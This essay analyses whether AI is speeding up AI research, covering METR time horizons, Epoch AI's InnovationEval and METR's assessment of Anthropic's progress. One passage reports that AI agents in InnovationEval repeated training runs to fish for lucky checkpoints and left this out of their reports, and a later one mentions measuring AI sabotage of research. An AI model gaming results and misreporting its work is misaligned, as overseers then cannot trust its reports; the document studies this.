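In Anthropic's test of research judgement, Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time. But according to BeInCrypto, the model saw each session as it stood before the researcher took a wrong turn. Even a mediocre adviser would often do better than a choice already known to be a mistake. The improvement from 51% for Opus 4.5 is more informative than the 64% itself.

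*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) gives better evidence that AI raised output, because it tracks the same employees over time. They produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase did not come only from hiring more productive staff. By August, AI agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. But employees' attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The agents' six hours were therefore worth far less than six more colleagues, because colleagues would read their own work.

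### Research without people

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test Epoch AI ran in October 2026 to see how well AI does research without human help. Two AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

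OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement, but it also made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both hid their failure. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out. People therefore had to check every result, which offsets some of the time that AI saves.

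The technique was hard to carry out as well as to invent. Newer models whose training data probably included the published paper still failed to match its results, and so did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text.

The test is limited because it covers only one innovation, which Epoch AI picked after it had succeeded. A human team with the same budget and instructions might also have found nothing. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research but is improving exceptionally fast.

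Daniel Paleka argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that tests of AI working alone are the wrong way to judge whether a laboratory's research is speeding up. A company can gain a lot by shortening the time between a researcher's idea and its result. This requires AI to turn instructions into code, run experiments, fix small faults, look for bugs and report problems. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and companies can train AI to do them, for instance by recording their own staff at work. Judging which ideas are good is harder to train because the evidence is sparse and arrives late.

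Paleka is right that poor results in InnovationEval are compatible with a substantial labour speedup. If researchers used to spend three-quarters of their time on the tasks Paleka lists, AI that did them instantly would make research four times as fast, even if it contributed no good ideas. But "says nothing" is too strong. If an agent can't complete a project and disguises its failures, people still have to choose ideas and check results, and the time this takes limits the speedup. InnovationEval is therefore stronger evidence against a 12-fold labour speedup than against a twofold one.

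### How a small speedup becomes a large one

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a simple model of how this help grows. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from the coding speedup, which equals 1 when AI gives no help. They subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially:

coding speedup after *t* months = 1 + *u* × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

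Here *u* is the excess speedup at the start, meaning the speedup minus one, and *d* is the excess's doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were a coding speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The excess would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19. That would put the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

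The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Its excess over one therefore grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of respect for researchers who think growth is slower. Amodei's figures rose from 5% to 15–20% in six months, which implies a doubling time of three to four months, as does the later rise in staff estimates from 4 to about 12. Exaggerating the excess by a constant factor would not change the doubling time, but it would come out too short if people exaggerate more as the models become more impressive.

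Suppose AI initially makes coding 2% faster and this percentage doubles every five months. Suppose also that coding is half of a researcher's work and that AI helps with nothing else. The table shows the resulting labour speedup converted into progress, using the same assumptions as the earlier table of labour speedups.

| Month | Coding speedup | Labour speedup | Progress speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
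| 0 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 21 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

For the first 20 months, no available test could detect the effect on progress. After 30 months, AI has more than doubled the speed of coding but has brought progress forward by only about one month in total. Someone who studied the trend at that point would see nothing unusual, yet 20 months later coding would be 21 times as fast. The progress figures in the last two rows are probably too low, because AI that good at coding would surely help with other research too.

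The example doesn't show that the growth will continue. A few surveys can't distinguish an exponential curve from the early part of an S-shaped one, and help with coding would eventually add little if people remained slow at everything else. So far, though, the forecasts have been too low. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace to mean that AI had already made progress 1.7 times as fast. Under their most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of that was less than 4%.

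The reply that AI was not yet useful enough is therefore strong for 2024 and 2025, but it weakens with every doubling. Its strength also depends on which estimate one accepts. With the conversion used in the table, Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 for April 2026 implies that progress was only about 12% faster, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in a benchmark trend. The staff's fourfold estimate implies that it was 50% faster. A sceptic who cites the staff survey in support of premise 3 should therefore expect a marked acceleration in 2026.

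## Why a real speedup can fail to show in the trend

Premise 4 of the missing-acceleration argument is that a speedup from AI would show in measured trends. Even a speedup as large as the 50% implied by the Anthropic staff survey might not show, because measurements are noisy, improvements take months to reach a public benchmark, other sources of progress may slow at the same time, and tests run out of hard tasks.

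### Noise

If time horizons double every seven months, they grow 3.3-fold in a year. If they double every six months, they grow fourfold, so after a year they are only about 22% longer than on the seven-month trend. If they double every 3.5 months, they grow almost 11-fold, which makes them more than three times as long as on the seven-month trend.

A lead of 22% is far smaller than the uncertainty in a single measurement. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A horizon 22% longer would be about 14.6 hours, which is well within that interval.

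The slope of the trend is more certain than any point on it, because it draws on many models and an error that affects them all equally cancels out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed the data without METR's assumption that the human completion times are exact. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That is precise enough to detect a doubling of the pace, but it leaves little margin for detecting a change in doubling time from seven months to six, which is only 14%. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. This possible bias remains untested.

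A rough calculation shows how long detection takes. Suppose a record-setting model comes out every two months, horizons scatter around the trend by a factor of about 1.5, and researchers know the old seven-month doubling time exactly. They have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (at the usual 5% level) once

(1/*d* − 1/7) × √(Σ*t*²) ≥ 2.8 × log<sub>2</sub> 1.5

Here *d* is the new doubling time in months, so the first bracket is the number of extra doublings per month. For each new model, *t* is the number of months since the speedup began.

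| Progress speedup | New doubling time in months | Horizon after one year, compared with the old trend | Time until detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 6.7 | 1.06 | Over five years |
| 1.17 | 6 | 1.22 | Two and a half years |
| 1.4 | 5 | 1.6 | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 14 months |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.3 | Nine months |

These times are optimistic, because nobody knows in advance when a speedup will begin and the estimate of the old trend has some error. With twofold scatter, they would be about 40% longer. An index that combines many benchmarks may scatter less, which would shorten them. The same proportional speedup is also easier to detect when horizons already double quickly. Detection takes about 30% less time if the doubling time starts at four months.

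The one large speedup in METR's data took even longer to confirm. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, so the doubling time fell from roughly seven and a half months to three and a half. METR at first had data from just six models and could only suspect a change, which its January 2026 update confirmed. The 50% speedup that Greenblatt saw in August 2025 was based on less than eight months of that year's data, but by the table's figures it needed 14.

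It takes even longer to find out whether progress has sped up once or is still speeding up. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves fitted the same data about equally well, so it could not determine a growth rate.

### Delay

Suppose in January an AI agent helps a researcher find a better way to train models. The team tries the idea on small models, then tests it at a larger scale in February and March. In April the company starts using it to train its next big model, and training finishes in July. Staff use the new model internally while others test its safety, and the company releases it in September. Outside evaluators publish a score in October, nine months after the discovery. Improvements to the last stages of training can affect published scores sooner, because a company can apply them to a model it already has.

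The final step, adding a released model to the trend, can take months by itself. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but METR didn't add it until February 2026. An evaluation usually takes METR one to two weeks or more, and it doesn't test every model. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

A constant delay only postpones an acceleration, but it matters a lot here because AI's help has been growing so fast. If the coding speedup in excess of 1x doubles every five months, as in Kokotajlo's central forecast, it was about 3.5 times smaller nine months ago. So when AI makes coding twice as fast, the newest public scores reflect work done nine months earlier, when AI made it only 1.3 times as fast. Researchers can therefore honestly report a large gain that barely shows in the public trend.

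A changing delay is more misleading because it alters the slope. Suppose a company used to release its models three months after finishing them, and over a year this delay lengthens to six months. The public then sees only nine months of the company's progress in those 12 months. If the company had sped up by a third, its public trend would look the same as before. More frequent releases, by contrast, can make steady progress look faster. Epoch AI checked for this by also drawing a continuous line between record-setting models, so that the number of releases would not affect the result.

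The companies' own data avoid part of the delay because they include unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that adding these models raises the estimated speedup at Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes it harder to explain the public scores as a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

Delay also matters when interpreting an apparent acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart for Anthropic in several ways and expected a reasonably long gap between a model's arrival and its effect on later models. If that's right, a new model's help can't explain a trend that steepens in the month the model arrives. Earlier models, or something other than AI, would have to be the cause.

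### Masking and double-counting

In 2025, readers of METR's first time-horizon results argued about whether forecasts that extend the trend should add a further speedup for AI's help with research. One commenter thought this would count the help twice. Research engineers were already reporting that AI made them more than three times as fast, and their productivity had probably been growing exponentially for about two years. On this view, the trend already included AI's help, and progress would have been somewhat slower without it.

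Another commenter replied that AI had so far sped up progress by only a few per cent, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect might later become large enough to make up for slower growth in computing power. Others doubted the threefold figure. One programmer, who worked in an area where AI was particularly useful, reported a gain of perhaps 1.5 times, or two times in a good week.

The trend could not have settled the dispute. If coding is half of a researcher's work, a threefold coding speedup speeds up their labour overall by a factor of about 1.7. Under the square-root rule for scarce compute, software then improves 1.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of progress, overall progress is 1.16 times as fast. A speedup that small would take about two and a half years to detect, so even the larger estimate was compatible with a trend with no visible acceleration.

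If AI always adds 10% to the pace of progress, the trend already includes its help, and adding that help to a forecast based on the trend counts it twice. If its contribution instead grows from 1% to 10% and then to 50%, the pace should rise. A steady trend then means either that the contribution is still small or that something else has slowed down by the same amount.

A real speedup may not show in the trend because the problems are getting harder, so each new improvement takes more effort. If AI supplies a growing part of that extra effort, the trend can stay straight while the human contribution shrinks.

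Slower growth in computing power can also hide a real speedup. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Companies keep using the chips they have, so growth in the total stock slows later than growth in sales. The slowdown could therefore help hide a speedup in 2025 and 2026, even though most of it came before AI gave researchers much help. If sales had grown sixfold a year for some time and then 2.5-fold a year from the start of 2024, the stock would have grown 3.9-fold in 2024, 2.9-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2026.

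Suppose training compute grows in step with this stock, and software adds two doublings of effective compute a year. Without help from AI, progress would fall from 4.0 doublings a year in 2024 to 3.4 in 2026. Keeping it at 4.0 would require software to improve about 1.3 times as fast, which takes a labour speedup of about 1.7. Slower growth in chips could therefore have offset roughly the help that AI was giving at the beginning of 2026. With a fourfold labour speedup, progress would still be over a third faster than in 2024. This explanation is weaker for a single leading company, which can buy a growing share of the world's chips.

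Reinforcement learning may mask AI's help with research in the near future. While it was a small part of the compute budget, companies could scale it up much faster than their total compute, which boosted growth in time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that this boost will fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the budget, and that horizons will return to slower growth. If they keep growing tenfold a year, something must have replaced the boost, and AI's help with research would be an obvious possibility, so a trend with no visible bend would be evidence of a speedup.

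To tell a masked speedup from no speedup, researchers need to measure software progress separately from compute. If scarce compute is offsetting AI's contribution, the compute needed to reach a fixed score should fall faster than before, even though overall progress looks unchanged. If harder problems are offsetting it, software efficiency will also appear to improve at the same rate as before. In that case, the best evidence would come from trials in which people do the same research with and without AI.

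METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is one such trial. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result for Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because everyone does the same task, people can't inflate the result by choosing work that AI is good at. But the trial covers a single task with an easily measured goal, and it compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

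### Benchmark ceilings and the shortage of long tasks

Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less. The January 2026 update increased the number of tasks taking at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, still called the larger set nearly saturated.

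Once a model can do almost everything in a test, its measured horizon depends on a handful of results. METR's 80% horizons are roughly five times shorter than its 50% horizons, which determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On that curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon succeeds at 64%. If METR had 31 such tasks, the stronger model would complete four or five more of them. Models with 100-hour and 200-hour horizons would succeed at 83% and 90% of the same tasks, a difference of about two tasks. Two faulty tasks, or two cases of undetected cheating, could then hide a real doubling or create a false one.

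Better long tasks are expensive to produce. About four people usually attempt each task, so a single 40-hour task would take about 160 hours of skilled work. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human completion time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. According to Cotra, such estimates are more common among the long tasks, which now matter most.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, tries to extend the range by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. It finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

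The new tasks can measure stronger models, but they also change what the test measures. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress in coding may speed up while judgement improves at its old pace. A combined score could then show a slowdown because METR had added more of the tasks that models do poorly on. To avoid this, evaluators would have to run older models on the new tasks and report coding and judgement separately. Automating AI research requires both, so slow progress in judgement could hold back a takeoff even if coding scores rose steeply.

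Ceilings can't explain every disappointing result. The internal horizons that Naam takes from OpenAI and Google are only minutes long at an 80% success rate, so plenty of harder work remains. If those horizons keep growing slowly for a year or two, people who expect a fast takeoff will need a different explanation.

### Predictions that could prove the explanations wrong

Someone who expects a takeoff could use the four explanations to dismiss any flat trend, blaming delay this year and masking next year, and still treat a rising trend as confirmation. That is inconsistent, because if the acceleration at Anthropic is evidence for a takeoff, its absence would have been evidence against one.

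The explanations are still reasonable if their supporters say beforehand what each predicts:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The lead over the old trend grows with each release | No lead after the times calculated above |
| Delay | Internal scores speed up first, and public scores follow within about a year | Internal scores stay on the old trend |
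| Masking by scarce compute | Software efficiency improves faster than before | Software efficiency improves at its old rate |
| Masking by harder problems | Trials show a large benefit from AI on realistic research | Trials show little benefit |
| Ceilings | Recent models differ more on new, longer tasks than on old ones | New tasks give the same doubling time |

The explanation that harder problems hide the speedup is the most difficult to test, because a large benefit in a trial would not prove that the benefit reaches finished models. A company would also have to show that its researchers now need more effort for each improvement than before.

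*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that would provide much of the missing data. Several concern human oversight, such as how often AI tries to sabotage research and how many of its errors reviewers miss. The metrics below are the most relevant to a hidden speedup.

| Metric | Expected change if AI is helping a lot | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
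| Compute needed for a fixed score | Falls faster | Better data or larger training runs |
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| How the company uses its compute | More goes to running AI for its own staff, relative to customers | Changes in customer demand |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Rises | Chip prices or larger training runs |
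| AI's part in major research decisions | Grows | Staff judge it differently over time |
| Trials of people, AI, and both together | AI alone catches up with the mixed teams | Tasks that happen to suit AI |

The number of researchers, another proposed metric, is a poor test. Companies might need fewer people if AI does more of the work. But Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable until full automation, because AI makes each of them more productive. Since AI could raise or lower hiring, a change in headcount is weak evidence of how much AI contributes.

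Chan and colleagues also warn that many of these metrics lag behind events. If people remain the bottleneck until AI takes over one last task, such as setting the direction of research, the resulting jump in speed might barely change the metrics. The metrics would be most useful combined with evidence on which human tasks remain and how long each one holds up a project.

Most of the data would have to come from the companies, which could understate their automation to avoid government intervention. They may also withhold data to protect commercial secrets, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions to METR's assessment. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps with industry-wide totals made public, and checks by independent organisations.

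The public trend will become a better test of whether AI is speeding up AI research with time. Suppose the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 was a true labour speedup, and that other leading developers gained as much. Overall progress should then be about 1.5 times as fast. Because time horizons already double every four months or so, that change would take about ten months to distinguish from noise. With another nine months for delay, it should be detectable in public time horizons by the end of 2027, provided that METR's longer tasks prove reliable. If AI's help has kept growing since April, the change should show up sooner.

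## Whether acceleration is still missing

Premise 5 is that the trends show no speedup of the expected size. Two changes of pace in the data could contradict it, one across the industry in 2024 and one at Anthropic from late 2025. In 2024, AI was not yet useful enough to researchers to have caused a speedup. METR thinks AI is the main cause of Anthropic's current pace, but most of its evidence is secret.

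### The speedup of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. METR's time horizons also began growing faster at about the same time. So claims in 2025 that AI progress had stayed on its old trend were mistaken.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether such bends depend on the choice of curve. It fitted each of its eight curves to the early data only and measured how well the curve predicted the next six months. Then it added one more model to the early data and repeated the test. A curve that bends to match past scores but predicts new ones badly does poorly on this test.

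Epoch AI applied the test to the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. It found strong evidence of acceleration in all but the WeirdML index. For the other three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

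The WeirdML result is weak evidence about the cause. If AI had been helping researchers find better methods of every kind, scores should have risen faster on most tests, whereas a new training method would mainly raise scores on the kinds of task that companies trained for. Companies have not focused on training for WeirdML's conditions, which give models only five attempts and no outside tools. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

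The timing is much stronger evidence. Coding agents were poor in 2024, and METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers down. To double the pace of progress, AI would have had to make researchers several times as fast. The more likely causes are reinforcement learning on a larger scale and models that use more computing power on each answer, which arrived within a few months of each other.

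The 2024 speedup therefore provides almost no evidence about whether automated research is self-reinforcing. It shows that a new training method can roughly double the pace of AI progress with little help from AI, which makes any later doubling harder to interpret.

By early 2026, time horizon estimates had become too noisy to show whether the pace had changed again. Cotra gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Taken literally, these estimates imply a doubling time of two months, but METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6 was also consistent with almost no progress.

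### The argument over Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that it represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in those two months. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* put the gain at more than eight months.

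By Anthropic's own figures, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend, about seven months of progress took place in the two months between the models.

Outsiders, however, estimated that Mythos was roughly on trend on the public ECI. Todd first thought the two indices disagreed and guessed that Anthropic's contained more coding and agentic tasks. A reader replied that the outside estimate only converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale, so both figures used the same data. The figures compared Mythos with different models. It was well ahead of earlier Anthropic models but close to the trend for the whole industry, which OpenAI had led.

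Todd considered four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large.
- AI was learning general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that made long tasks much easier.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could work three times as fast.

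Todd thought the first two explanations most plausible. The last fails because the researchers who built Mythos had only earlier models to help them, and those models didn't speed up their work enough. If software supplies half of progress, and labour and experiment compute matter equally, then tripling the pace of progress would require software to improve five times as fast, which would require a 25-fold labour speedup. Anthropic's staff reported a median twofold speedup from Opus 4.6, and Todd suspected that such reports were too high.

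Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic released soon after Mythos Preview, was also evidence for the large-model explanation. It scored about one point above the old trend, within the normal error. If research in general had sped up, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. However, some of the methods behind it may have dated from before any speedup, which would weaken this evidence.

A larger model doesn't necessarily take an exceptional amount of compute to train. Forecasting AI Futures speculated that Anthropic trained Mythos with about 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, roughly what the long-run trend in training compute would predict. That could still have been a big step up for Anthropic, and leaked information pointed to a new tier of models above Opus. If so, the jump might be temporary, and later models might return to a slower pace.

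Todd's review also warns that a combined trend can accelerate even when none of its parts does. The revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's rising share of the total could explain this pattern, because its revenue had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. If one company starts with revenue of 9 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. The trend in an industry's record scores can steepen for the same reason when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

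### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most direct test of premise 5 so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. The staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR had Anthropic's scores for unreleased models but did not ask to test those models itself.

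METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions used to turn benchmark results into a scale. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. The benchmark data alone therefore make a speedup likely but don't establish its size.

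Most of the METR team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. They based this judgement partly on information that Anthropic did not let METR publish.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its models look worse by comparison.

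The 2024 speedup may also contribute. OpenAI was already improving at its faster pace during most of METR's baseline period, so a baseline that includes OpenAI's models is steeper than one with only Anthropic's models. The same recent progress looks like a smaller acceleration against that steeper baseline.

### A single jump or a steeper trend

Unreleased models matter because a single jump and a lasting change of slope look almost the same at first. The table starts in October 2025 and uses rounded slopes of 15 and 29 AECI points a year, close to those in METR's graph. Its jump is 5.8 points, the amount by which Mythos Preview exceeded Anthropic's old trend.

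| Months since October 2025 | Old trend continues | Old trend plus a jump at Mythos Preview | Steeper trend from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 13 | 14.5 |
| 9 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| 12 | 15 | 21 | 29 |

The single jump and the steeper trend differ by about one point after six months, which is too little to tell them apart, and by about eight points after a year. Public data in the autumn of 2026 included few models from the second half of that year, so an outsider could still argue for a single jump. Anthropic's internal scores included newer models, which stayed close to the steeper line.

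METR dated these models by the day most Anthropic employees could first use them. That date is better than the release date for studying feedback, because a model can help with research as soon as staff have it.

The scores of the unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone, but they are compatible with a jump followed by a more moderate acceleration. dprkay redrew METR's graph with both a jump and an acceleration, and found that it fitted well if the slope after Mythos was 1.63 times the earlier slope. The ratio was 1.69 when dprkay allowed ten weeks for Mythos to begin affecting research. Both figures are within METR's range but below two, so the estimate of the lasting speedup depends partly on whether one treats Mythos as a special case.

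Later Opus models are some evidence against the large-model explanation, because Opus belongs to the smaller tier. When dprkay left out Mythos models, the remaining models' scores rose by almost 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. Part of the rise may be Opus catching up, since a company can train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The Opus line can't stay steeper for long without overtaking the Mythos line, so the next few models should show whether the two settle at the new pace or the old one.

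### Training compute and other causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had access to Anthropic's training records, although the published report leaves out much of the detail. If training compute grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, it contributed equally to both slopes and cannot explain the difference between them.

An increase in training compute growth large enough to double the pace would have been hard to miss. If effective compute used to double four times a year, twice through training compute and twice through software, then doubling that pace without faster software progress would require training compute to double six times a year. It would grow 64-fold annually instead of fourfold. Even a pace 1.4 times as fast would require training compute to grow about 12-fold a year.

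Ruling out training compute still leaves several explanations besides AI. Anthropic could have hired more researchers, bought more chips for experiments, or adopted a better training method. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and a third favoured a "non-AI factor" that Anthropic redacted.

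Other staff described direct help from AI. One said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they were trying far more ideas. Trying more ideas would speed up research if some of the extra ones worked, but this account does not show by how much. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

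METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase and other causes 0.2. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Progress speedup if AI causes 80% of the increase | Progress speedup if AI causes 50% |
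|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The results range from a speedup that could easily go unnoticed in a flat-looking trend to a speedup that believers in a gradual takeoff would expect. Someone can accept that Anthropic has sped up and still think AI's contribution is modest.

### The rival explanation from OpenAI's history

The best argument for a smaller contribution is the comparison with 2024. nostalgebraist separated the ECI trend by company and found that the industry's speedup in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast, overtook the others and set the record scores for a while. Anthropic's trend showed no such change in 2024 but became about twice as steep in late 2025, which is visible from the public index alone.

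If AI agents had caused a new speedup on top of the old one, the industry's best scores might now be rising four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, the companies have each doubled their pace once, at different times. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply began to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year or more after OpenAI did.

METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. If both are true, the boost from those other causes must have faded while AI's help grew enough to replace it. This could have happened, because a company can expand reinforcement learning quickly only until it takes up much of the compute budget. But OpenAI's pace stayed high for a long time after 2024, when AI was still of little help to researchers, so a year of fast progress is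 not enough to show that AI has become the main cause.

The evidence METR could not publish, including estimates of algorithmic progress, may support its view. Outsiders can use OpenAI's trend as a test. OpenAI has already had its boost from reasoning models, and its researchers now use coding agents heavily. If such agents can double the pace of progress, OpenAI's scores should begin to rise faster a second time. If they stay on their trend since 2024 and Anthropic's stay on a similar one, nostalgebraist's explanation will look much more plausible.

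### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic has a reason to measure its own acceleration, because its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as an early warning. In its August 2026 public risk report, the company placed itself just short of a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not think it was twice as fast yet.

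The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR used the report's data to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators Anthropic tracks, and argued that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The criticism is fair, since no available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

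METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, concluded from METR's figures that Anthropic had already met it.

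The choice of baseline makes that conclusion less certain. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. If the fastest earlier pace was 20% above that average, a doubling by METR's measure is only a 1.67-fold increase by the policy's.

### Objections to the assessment

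METR studied a single company that had recently taken the lead. If developers speed up at different times, the one in the lead will often have sped up recently, even when the industry as a whole has not. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers are included is consistent with this. The drop also means that METR's figure should not be used as a measure of the pace of AI in general.

The restriction to well-specified tasks is at least as important, because scores on them may rise faster than the ability to do open-ended research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November, and he welcomed the move toward such tests. An acceleration confined to well-specified tasks would still contradict the usual case for premise 5, because people who say the trend is flat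 rely on the same kind of benchmark.

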